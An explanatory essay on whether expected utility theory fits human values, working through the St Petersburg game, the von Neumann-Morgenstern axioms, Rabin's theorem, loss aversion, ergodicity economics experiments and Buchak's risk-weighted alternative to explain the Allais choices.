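# Can expected utility theory be made to fit human values, and what would have to be added to it?

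## Expected value, expected utility and what the numbers mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of choice between options with uncertain results. It represents a person's values by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher the more the person prefers that outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. People often make choices that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. For about seventy years, economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over whether the theory leaves out something people care about or whether these choices are mistakes.

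Expected utility theory began as a correction to a simpler theory. Early students of probability priced a gamble at its expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. That is a sensible price for someone who buys thousands of such tickets, since the wins and losses even out, but it works much less well for someone who buys only one.

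### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a puzzle about dice in a letter to a colleague, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the modern version, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, and on the third $8.

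The probability that the game ends on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible ending adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum has no limit, so anyone who prices gambles by expected value should be willing to trade a house for one turn at a game that pays $2 half the time and at most $4 three-quarters of the time. Nobody would make that trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25 to play, and many commentators agree with him.

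Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the best-known answer in a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He started with a pauper who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The payoffs and odds are the same for both men, so the ticket's value to each must depend on something else. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. In symbols, du = b·dx/x, where x is wealth and b is a constant, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. Doubling a fortune then adds the same amount of utility whether the fortune is a thousand ducats or a million.

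Now take a player with no other wealth. A prize of 2ⁿ dollars has utility log(2ⁿ), which is n × log 2. The expected utility of the game is

log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …)

and the series in the brackets adds up to 2. The total is 2 × log 2, or log 4, the utility of four dollars in hand. So the game is worth $4. (Bernoulli's own prizes started at one ducat instead of two, which halves the answer.) In his version the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns a hundred and six to someone who owns a thousand.

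The same curve explains why people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. Bernoulli imagined Caius, a Petersburg merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. The expected loss is 500 rubles and the insurer charges 800, so Caius should refuse if he goes by expected value. With logarithmic utility, he should buy the insurance if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and the insurer should offer it if he has at least about 14,243 rubles, so both can gain from the contract.

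Bernoulli still took an average, but of utilities instead of amounts of money. He knew that his curve would not fit everyone. For example, a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom may value them more than a poorer man would. Ten years earlier, Cramer had proposed a different curve, the square root. Neither curve fully solves the puzzle because, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, large enough prizes can offset the player's declining interest in money. If the prize on toss n is worth 2ⁿ units of utility instead of 2ⁿ dollars, the expected utility is infinite. One reply, which the economist Kenneth Arrow favoured, is that a rational person's utility has an upper limit.

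### The four axioms

Bernoulli kept the averaging from the old rule without giving a separate argument for it. He also didn't explain where the numbers come from for outcomes that have no price. Asking people to rank the outcomes and assigning numbers in that order is not enough, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker rates getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes are instead rated 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4. The walker should now leave the umbrella even though the ranking is the same, so the gaps between the numbers must mean something as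 well as their order.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to give the gaps a meaning. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that give each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and set out four consistency conditions, or axioms, for those preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates the theory with holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village, and these can illustrate all four axioms. Suppose a traveller likes Paris best and the village least.

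- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered Rome for certain or a coin toss between Paris and the village, she has an answer, even if the answer is that she doesn't mind.
- Transitivity: since she prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to the village, she prefers Paris to the village. If her preferences ran in a circle, she would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up where she began, with less money.
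- Continuity: a middling outcome is always equal in worth to some gamble between a better and a worse one. At some probability of Paris, with the village as the alternative, the gamble is exactly as good to her as Rome.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. Because she prefers Paris to Rome, she also prefers a 60 percent chance of Paris to a 60 percent chance of Rome when the other 40 percent is the village in both cases.

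Most of the trouble concerns the independence axiom, which many people violate in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People who cannot rank two goods violate completeness, and people who refuse to risk one good for another at any odds violate continuity.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. This means that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem. Li has checked a proof of it for any finite set of outcomes using Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of an argument.

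### Measuring one utility

The proof also gives a way to measure utility, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. We assign 0 to the worst outcome, the village, and 1 to Paris. We then offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble between Paris and the village, and vary the odds. She takes Rome when the chance of Paris is 50 percent and the gamble when it is 90 percent. Suppose she is indifferent at 70 percent. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the utility of Rome is also 0.7.

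That number also bears on her other choices. Take a lottery that gives Paris or Rome with equal chances, and another that gives Paris with probability 0.8 and the village otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the second has 0.8, so she should prefer the first. Rome is worth the same to her as a 70 percent chance of Paris and the village otherwise, and by the independence axiom she can replace Rome with that gamble in the first lottery without making the lottery better or worse. The 50 percent chance of Rome then becomes a 35 percent chance of Paris and a 15 percent chance of the village. This brings the total chance of Paris to 85 percent, compared with 80 percent in the second lottery. One can reduce every lottery in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities, which is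 why the theory uses that average rather than some other sum.

The measurement assumes that a 70 percent chance counts for exactly 0.7 in the traveller's thinking. If she dislikes gambling itself, or if 70 percent feels to her more like 60, she will want better odds before giving up Rome, and the figure for Rome will rise even though she likes the city no more than before.

### A scale like temperature

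Choosing 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the village has a utility of 1, Rome 3.8 and Paris 5. The two lotteries then have expected utilities of 4.4 and 4.2, so the first is still better. Multiplying by any positive constant and adding any other constant preserves all the traveller's preferences between lotteries, and the theorem also establishes that no other change does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory, compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 changes the number but not the temperature.

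Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. Rome lies 70 percent of the way from the village to Paris on both the old scale and the new one. Ratios of the utilities themselves are not preserved, since Rome has 70 percent of Paris's utility on one scale and 76 percent on the other. It is therefore meaningless to say that Paris is "twice as good" as some third place. The zero point is also arbitrary, so an outcome at 0 need not be neutral or worthless to the traveller. Physicists eventually found an absolute zero for temperature, but the four axioms do not supply one for utility.

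The values of one person who obeys the axioms can be quantified. Her utilities measure how much risk of the worst outcome she would accept to have a chance at the best instead of a middling outcome for certain. They don't measure how much value there is in her life, or whether Rome matters more to her than to her neighbour. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10 is like treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving. Adding up utilities across people requires a further assumption about how their scales line up.

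### What utility is

Theorists disagree about what the traveller's 0.7 measures. For the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, utility was pleasure or happiness. Most economists now treat it as only a compact record of which lotteries the traveller prefers. Her preferences need not be selfish, and she could give a high number to an outcome in which somebody else goes to Paris. Other theorists think the numbers measure the strength of her desire, a real quantity in her mind for which her choices are only evidence. For the philosopher John Broome, a higher utility means that an outcome is objectively better, whatever she wants.

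Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the representation theorem cannot settle what the numbers mean, even though it derives utilities from preferences alone. They point out that we can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. In their fuller example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the acts that keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, so they no longer describe what he wants. A critic can reply that no one's preferences could diverge from their beliefs and desires in this way, but that is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

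Meacham and Weisberg also criticise the use of the theorem to show that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. Suppose Jones has a glass of old whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility of all his options, given his own beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. He has broken none of the axioms as long as his preferences as a whole match those of some imaginary puritan who does maximise expected utility. To show that Jones acted irrationally, one must also assume that the utilities in the theorem are his real ones. Meacham and Weisberg see no evidence for this as a factual claim. If it is instead a definition, everyone who has utilities maximises expected utility automatically, so there is no point in telling people to do so.

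How serious a problem this is depends on what the theorem is used for. It is the right tool for finding out whether a set of choices fits some assignment of numbers, because that only requires people to choose as if they had those utilities. It is a poor tool for deciding whether a misfit is a mistake. If utility is just a summary of preferences, there is no underlying desire that a choice could fail to satisfy, and we can observe only that the preferences conflict with each other. A person can fail to act on their utilities if those are real desires, as people who give in to temptation often say they have done.

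Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, instead questions what "preference" means. If preferring means liking more, preferences need not be consistent, since a reasonable person can both like and dislike the company of someone who is witty and callous. If it means choosing, what a person prefers can change with the other options available. If it means expecting more goodness from one option than from another, preferences do obey the consistency axioms, but then expected goodness guides the choice and utility is redundant. Wedgwood accepts this result and holds that a rational choice maximises expected goodness of a special kind, which he calls choiceworthiness.

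The kind has to be special because of a difficulty he raises himself. For any ordinary good, it seems reasonable to choose 100 units for certain over an even chance of 201 units or none, although the gamble has the higher average. Choiceworthiness must therefore be defined so that averaging it gives acceptable answers. That looks like a serious problem, because a measure of goodness designed to fit the averaging rule cannot also be independent evidence for the rule. It also may not differ much from the utilities it was meant to replace.

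### Where a missing term could go

People use expected utility theory both to describe how people choose and as a standard for how they should. If most people violate the independence axiom, the theory is wrong as a description, but those people may still be choosing badly. Someone who defends the theory as a standard can accept the results of every experiment against it and ask whether the subjects would stand by their answers.

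On either reading, a choice that doesn't fit the theory is a reason to consider adding to it, and the formula has a limited number of places for an addition. Expected utility is the sum of p × u(x) over the possible outcomes, where x is an outcome, u its utility and p its probability. Suppose that Caius owns 50,000 rubles besides the cargo and pays 800 rubles for the insurance, although by Bernoulli's curve he should not.

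Perhaps the descriptions of the outcomes leave something out. An uninsured merchant spends weeks worrying about the weather, and if "cargo arrives after weeks of worry" is a different outcome from "cargo arrives", paying for insurance may be worth it. Redescribing outcomes this way keeps all four axioms, but it is dangerously easy. Meacham and Weisberg mention shoppers who will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always explain this by a special joy in bargains. But a utility that includes every impulse and habit is, in Meacham and Weisberg's words, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and it can't predict behaviour because it would fit whatever people did.

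Alternatively, the utility function may have the wrong shape because Caius minds losing wealth more than a logarithmic function implies. A more sharply curved function is also consistent with the axioms, but it commits him to more, because the same function has to apply to every other gamble he takes with his money.

The problem could instead be the weights. If Caius treats the 5 percent chance of a wreck as though it were 8 percent, the insurance is a good buy even with Bernoulli's curve. But once the weights differ from the probabilities, we can no longer substitute a 70 percent chance of Paris for Rome, and the independence axiom no longer holds in general.

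The last place is outside the sum. Caius may have the utilities and weights that Bernoulli gave him and pay anyway, because working out the odds is a nuisance or because he gets the arithmetic wrong. Neither reason changes what he values.

Nobody could tell from this one payment which of these explanations is right, but further choices would help. If worry is the reason, Caius should care less about insurance when he will get no news of the ship until it docks. If his utility curve is bent, he should be equally cautious over coin tosses for the same stakes. If he tends to inflate small chances, he should want lottery tickets too. And if he got the sum wrong, he should want his 800 rubles back when somebody goes through it with him.

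## Refusing a small favourable bet

A woman is offered a coin toss in which she loses $100 on tails and wins $110 on heads. The bet is worth $5 on average, and many people would turn it down. A curved utility function can account for the refusal, but under Bernoulli's logarithmic function she should refuse only if she owns less than $1,100 in all. Suppose she would refuse however rich she was. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that no believable curve fits this behaviour, because if she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize.

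### Rabin's theorem

Her refusal means that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. On average, then, a dollar she could win is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, as much to her as a dollar she could lose. Rabin also assumed that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer. So an extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to her after winning as after losing, when she would have $210 less.

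One fall of that size would be harmless, but she would also refuse the bet if she were $210 richer, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by the same factor again. If she were $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most 39 percent of what it is worth to her now. If she were $21,000 richer, it would be worth less than 1/13,000 of what it is worth to her now.

To find the loss that outweighs every possible gain, let one unit be the utility of the last $100 she owns. Winning $110 adds at most one unit, because she refuses the bet. Once she has won it she would refuse again, so the next $110 adds at most what losing $100 would then cost her. That $100 is the top part of the $110 she has just won, and is worth at most 10/11 of it. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and

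1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11

so no prize can add more than 11 units.

Losses grow as she gets poorer. The first $100 costs one unit and the second at least one more. When she is $200 down she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 costs at least as much as winning $110 would add. Those $110 are worth at least 1.1 units, since dollars are worth no less to her now than when she was richer. The fourth $100 costs at least as much as the third, and the cost rises by another tenth with every further $200. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

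2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2 units

and an even chance of losing 12.2 units or gaining at most 11 is a bad bet, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

### Would she refuse at every level of wealth?

Rabin described his theorem as assuming only that the utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) admires the result but thinks this description understates what the theorem assumes. The key assumption, in his view, is that the same caution about small stakes holds across a wide range of wealth, which under expected utility already implies a great deal about the utility function's shape.

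The philosopher Brad Armendt doubts that the premise is true of one person at one time. A person's utility function describes her preferences now, including her present preferences about what to do if she were richer. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt says that he might turn down the $110 bet as things are, but would take it if he had $100,000 more. Rabin's theorem does not apply to anyone with such preferences. The result is still serious for an economist who wants a single utility curve for a whole population of rich and poor people.

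This is a fair point about logic, but it helps less than it seems to, because the range can be narrow. Suppose she would refuse the bet only at levels of wealth between $1,000 below her present one and $10,000 above it. By the same arithmetic, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $700,000. If the range stops at $5,000 above, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $15,000. To avoid this, she would have to start accepting the small bet within a few thousand dollars of her present wealth, and it is hard to see why so small a difference would change her mind.

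Armendt adds in a footnote that he could judge now that he would take the bet if he were richer, but find once he was richer that his preferences had changed and he no longer wanted it. This seems quite likely psychologically. It is also a large concession, because someone who refuses the bet at each level of wealth as she reaches it has a utility function that changes as her wealth does.

### Weighting losses more than gains

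Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, builds that movement in. It assigns values to gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually what the person has at the moment, and gives losses extra weight. Leaving out its other parts, the value of a change x is

v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = λx for a loss

where λ (lambda) is a parameter greater than 1. With λ = 2, the bet is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, so she refuses it. She refuses it at every level of wealth, because the reference point moves when her wealth does. But she will risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,000. Rabin's absurd conclusion disappears because the extra weight applies where gains turn into losses and does not build up with every $210. Rabin himself thought that loss aversion, as this extra weight is called, was the main explanation.

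Expected utility theory can accommodate this refusal if outcomes are redescribed as changes in wealth. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in this way, arguing that Rabin had refuted the expected utility of wealth but that the expected utility of income does not share the problem. The four axioms can hold for lotteries over gains and losses, but a given amount of money then no longer has a fixed utility.

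For example, if someone gives the woman $100 and then offers her the bet, she refuses and keeps the $100. Suppose instead that, before she has received anything, she can choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing. The final amounts and probabilities are the same, but she no longer counts any outcome as a loss, so she values the gamble at $105 and takes it. Critics of loss aversion as a standard for choice have cases like this in mind. If her choice depends on the order in which somebody describes the money, it is hard to say how she values it.

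Armendt accepts that such reversals are irrational but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that people choose a course of action from a starting point, which can reasonably affect how good the course is. A theory of rational choice could distinguish gains from losses without approving of every way of setting the reference point.

A second objection to loss aversion concerns counting bets one at a time. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who would refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long series of them. According to *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson 2022), Stephen Ross later showed that this can be consistent with expected utility, while Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler attributed it to "myopic loss aversion", a habit of feeling each loss separately. The woman with λ = 2 behaves like the colleague. If she considers 100 of the $110 bets as a package,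 the average gain is $500 and the chance of an overall loss is 31 percent. The formula values this package at about +$284, so she accepts it. If the bets arrive separately, she refuses all 100 and gives up the average gain of $500.

Loss aversion looks most like a value when a person would go on feeling the loss, as she might after giving up a home she is used to. It looks most like a mistake when the wording of the choice determines what she counts as a loss, or when she refuses bets one at a time that she would accept together. Refusing the small bet looks more like a mistake if she expects many more like it, and some economists go further and treat caution over small stakes as a miscalculation.

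### A utility function that depends on how wealth grows

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues at the London Mathematical Laboratory propose a different addition, which they call ergodicity economics. In it, people try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time, and the utility curve that achieves this depends on how gains and losses combine.

Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, illustrates the idea with a player who has $100 and tosses a coin 100 times. Heads raises her wealth by 50 percent and tails cuts it by 40 percent. Her average wealth over all possible runs grows by 5 percent a toss, to about $13,150. But a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a run with fifty of each leaves her with 52 cents. A very few runs with enormous winnings account for the high average. If heads instead adds $50 and tails subtracts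 $40, she gains an average of $5 a toss both across all runs and over the long run of a single one. Physicists call a quantity ergodic when those two averages agree.

For the fastest growth, the player should maximise expected wealth when changes add up and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply. One formula covers both cases:

f(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here x is wealth and η (eta) measures risk aversion. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, and as η approaches 1 it becomes the logarithm. Economists usually assume that η differs from person to person but stays fixed for each. Peters and his colleagues predict that it varies with circumstances but is the same for everyone. Lawson worked out which axioms this requires. He starts with conditions much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and adds that a person ranks the ways her wealth could develop by their long-run growth.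 This extra axiom determines the curve, so a personal taste for risk can enter only through a further parameter.

The proposal does badly at explaining why people refuse the $110 bet. Collins points out that a growth maximiser should accept any additive bet with a positive average and no risk of ruin. If her wealth grows multiplicatively, she should use the logarithm and refuse the bet only if her wealth is below $1,100. Growth maximising also gives losses no extra weight. It does make the testable prediction that the same person's utility function will change when the rules of a game change.

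### Testing the prediction in Copenhagen

Meder and colleagues (2021) ran the first such test on 18 people, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, and found greater risk aversion when changes multiplied. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, registering their design and analysis before collecting data. They published it in *PLOS Computational Biology* in July 2026 as *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Peters is a co-author of that paper.

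Sixty-eight people in Copenhagen took part, none with training in finance, mathematics or psychology. Ten were excluded, mostly for failing to learn the task, which left 58. Each person played two sessions in random order, starting each part with 1,000 points. Nine abstract images stood for changes in wealth. In the additive session, each image always added or subtracted the same number of points, from −407 to +440.5. In the multiplicative session, each image always multiplied the player's points by the same factor, from 0.427 to 2.164. Nobody told the players about this difference. They learned what each image did by watching their wealth change over 135 trials.

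Players then made 160 choices in each session, with 2.2 seconds for each. Each choice was between two gambles, and each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images. A coin toss settled the chosen gamble at once, and the new total appeared on the screen. Players were paid real money based on their final totals, up to 5,000 kroner (about $730) and about $75 on average.

If players maximise growth, η should be 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one. The group estimates were 0.10 (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46), and all 58 players had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. Players who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, but the change of rules affected the estimates far more than the differences between people did.

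The additive estimate is also a problem for loss aversion. A player who gave losses double weight would have avoided the wider gambles in that session and produced an η well above zero. Loss aversion may not have shown up because no option let the players stay where they were. Skjold and colleagues paired gambles with gambles so that a general liking or dislike of gambling would not affect the results, but this also removed the safe option that the woman with the $110 bet prefers.

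### The economists' objections

Peters has claimed that expected utility theory as a whole rests on a hidden assumption of ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that the theory makes no assumption about time. It weighs the possible outcomes of a choice, even if the choice is never repeated. They are right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the average from the independence axiom without assuming that anyone lives through it, and no experiment could change that.

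They also argue that growth is a poor goal, using an example with a starting wealth of $10,000 and three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10 to the power of −200,000 instead. B has a more than 99.9 percent chance of producing $10 million, and practically everyone would choose it. But the average growth rate, measured in powers of ten, is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser must choose A.

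The same example counts against Bernoulli's logarithm, but a defender of expected utility can choose another utility curve. Peters cannot, because in his theory the way wealth grows determines the curve. Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they can spend along the way, such as while raising children, and that many outcomes, such as a week in Rome, have no growth rate.

Their remaining objections were to the first experiment, which they saw in a preliminary version. Players there did not see their running total, and only 10 of their 312 choices in each session counted. The consequences were harder to work out in the session where changes multiplied, so players may have been more cautious in it because they were less sure of the odds. Skjold and colleagues dealt with much of this by showing the total throughout, making every choice count and no longer steering the sequences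 of images that players learned from. Their players also learned to rank the images equally well in both sessions, but that check is limited because someone can know which of two images is better without knowing by how much.

Another objection survives. Doctor and colleagues said that one should apply expected utility to the final payment, since that is all the players receive, and not to each round separately. A player might have a fixed logarithmic utility for her final total. When changes multiply, the logarithm of that total is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, so she should judge every gamble by the expected logarithm of its factor, as a growth maximiser would. When changes add up, a gamble over a few hundred points may be small compared with the total she expects to finish with, and then she should choose more nearly by the average outcome. Her choices could therefore shift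 in the direction that Skjold and colleagues observed without any change in her utility function. How far they would shift depends on what she expects to happen later in the game. Lawson notes that a full calculation of this kind for the first experiment would be beyond most supercomputers, so real players would need some short cut. But the version of expected utility that growth maximising beat in 2026 treats each round separately.

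Collins raised a puzzle about the first experiment that also applies to the second. The players had money outside the laboratory. For somebody with $20,000 in savings, even a logarithmic utility curve is almost straight over a payment of a few hundred dollars. A player maximising the growth of all her wealth should therefore have had an η near 0 in both sessions. Instead, the players behaved as if their points were all the wealth they had. This is a problem both for growth maximising and for the expected utility of total wealth. The players took a narrow view, like the woman who judges each $110 bet separately. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) argues more generally that every theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) say in their *Reply* that this critique misunderstands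 their theory, but the players' narrow view does seem to need a psychological explanation.

It is also unclear whether players would make the same choices if they had longer to think. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues gave people online an imaginary €1,000 and 80 choices between bets with equal averages but different spreads (*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, 2022). People were more cautious when bets multiplied their money than when bets added or subtracted fixed amounts, but only if they had to decide quickly. The Copenhagen players were all under similar pressure, with a limit of 2.2 seconds. If the effect fades with time to think, it is probably a quick and often useful habit rather than a considered view about risk.

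## The Allais choices and attitudes to risk

Rabin's theorem rules out plausible utility functions but not implausible ones. Maurice Allais had already published a harder case for expected utility theory in 1953, a pair of choices that no utility function can explain.

The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

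Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If these people maximise expected utility, their two preferences imply that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

and these contradict each other whatever the three numbers are.

The axiom that fails is independence. To see why, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles all the gambles.

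| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99 percent gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11 percent chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10 percent chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The two choices are identical on the first eleven tickets, and within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks. Under the independence axiom, the payoff on those 89 tickets cannot affect which option is better, so anyone who takes the sure million should also take the 11 percent chance of a million. Decision theorists call this form of the axiom the sure-thing principle.

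People who choose the other way can give a reason. In the first choice, taking the 99 percent gamble means risking a guaranteed fortune. In the second, they will probably win nothing whichever option they take, so they may as well try for the larger prize. One could save the axiom by counting the regret of giving up a sure million as part of the outcome, or accept the reason as it stands and add a term for it to the expected utility formula.

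### A risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes such a term in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. She describes two people who prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Under expected utility theory, both must have a curved utility function, though only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

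Buchak's addition is easiest to see if we calculate expected utility by starting with the worst outcome, then adding each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. If dollars stand for utility, a gamble that pays $1 half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $4 a quarter of the time is worth 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2, the same as the ordinary average. Buchak applies a risk function, r, to each of those chances before multiplying. If r(p) = p², the chances of ½ and ¼ become ¼ and 1/16, and the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

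In general, if the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, and p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ the chance of getting x₃ or better and so on, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and each person has their own. Someone with r(p) = p maximises ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex risk function, which gets steeper as p approaches 1. One example is r(p) = p². The chance that two separate plays of a gamble both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, so a person with this function values a gamble at the average of the worse of two plays.

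Call that person Rhoda, and let her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Her four options are then worth:

- Sure million: 1
- 99 percent gamble: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- 11 percent chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10 percent chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

Rhoda takes the sure million and then the 10 percent chance of $5 million, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the 99 percent gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.09. Rhoda chooses differently because she gives the step from a 99 percent chance to certainty a weight of 0.0199, over nine times the weight she gives the step from 10 to 11 percent. She would make the same Allais choices whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as $1 million.

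Rhoda would also refuse the coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110. If she values each dollar equally, the toss is worth −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50 to her, however rich she is. But she would risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize above $3,000, so she avoids Rabin's absurd conclusion. She also avoids the reversal that is a problem for loss aversion. An even chance of $210 or nothing is worth $52.50 to her, so she takes the sure $100 however the choice is worded.

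Adding a risk function makes utilities harder to measure. Under expected utility theory, the traveller who was indifferent between Rome and a 70 percent chance of Paris had a utility of 0.7 for Rome. If she has Rhoda's risk function, the figure is 0.7² = 0.49. Buchak proves that a full enough set of preferences still determines both the utilities and the risk function, but separating them requires asking many more questions.

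### Attitude or distortion?

The formula is older than Buchak's use of it. The economist John Quiggin published it in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman built a similar one into their 1992 version of prospect theory. They offered it as a description of how people choose, not as a recommendation.

The weights they estimated also differ in shape from Rhoda's. A typical person in their data treats a 1 percent chance of a prize as about 5.5 percent and a 99 percent chance as about 91 percent. Such a person tends to buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Rhoda would not buy lottery tickets, because she treats a 1 percent chance of a prize as 0.01 percent. But if she owned the merchant Caius's cargo, she would treat its 95 percent chance of arriving as about 90 percent, which nearly doubles the weight she gives to a wreck. So someone can give extra weight to small chances of disaster without doing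 the same for small chances of a fortune.

Rhoda's risk function measures how much possible gain she will give up to protect herself against ending up with something worse. Buchak regards it as neither a belief nor a desire, since Rhoda understands the 99 percent chance correctly and doesn't want the million more when it is certain. Buchak argues that how much a person wants each outcome, and how likely it is, don't settle how much gain to give up for this protection. Under expected utility theory, everyone must settle this in the same way, by averaging, and she sees no reason why every rational person must agree to that.

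A defender of expected utility will answer that the independence axiom is the reason. But someone who finds the Allais choices sensible already has grounds to doubt that axiom, so the defender needs a separate argument for it.

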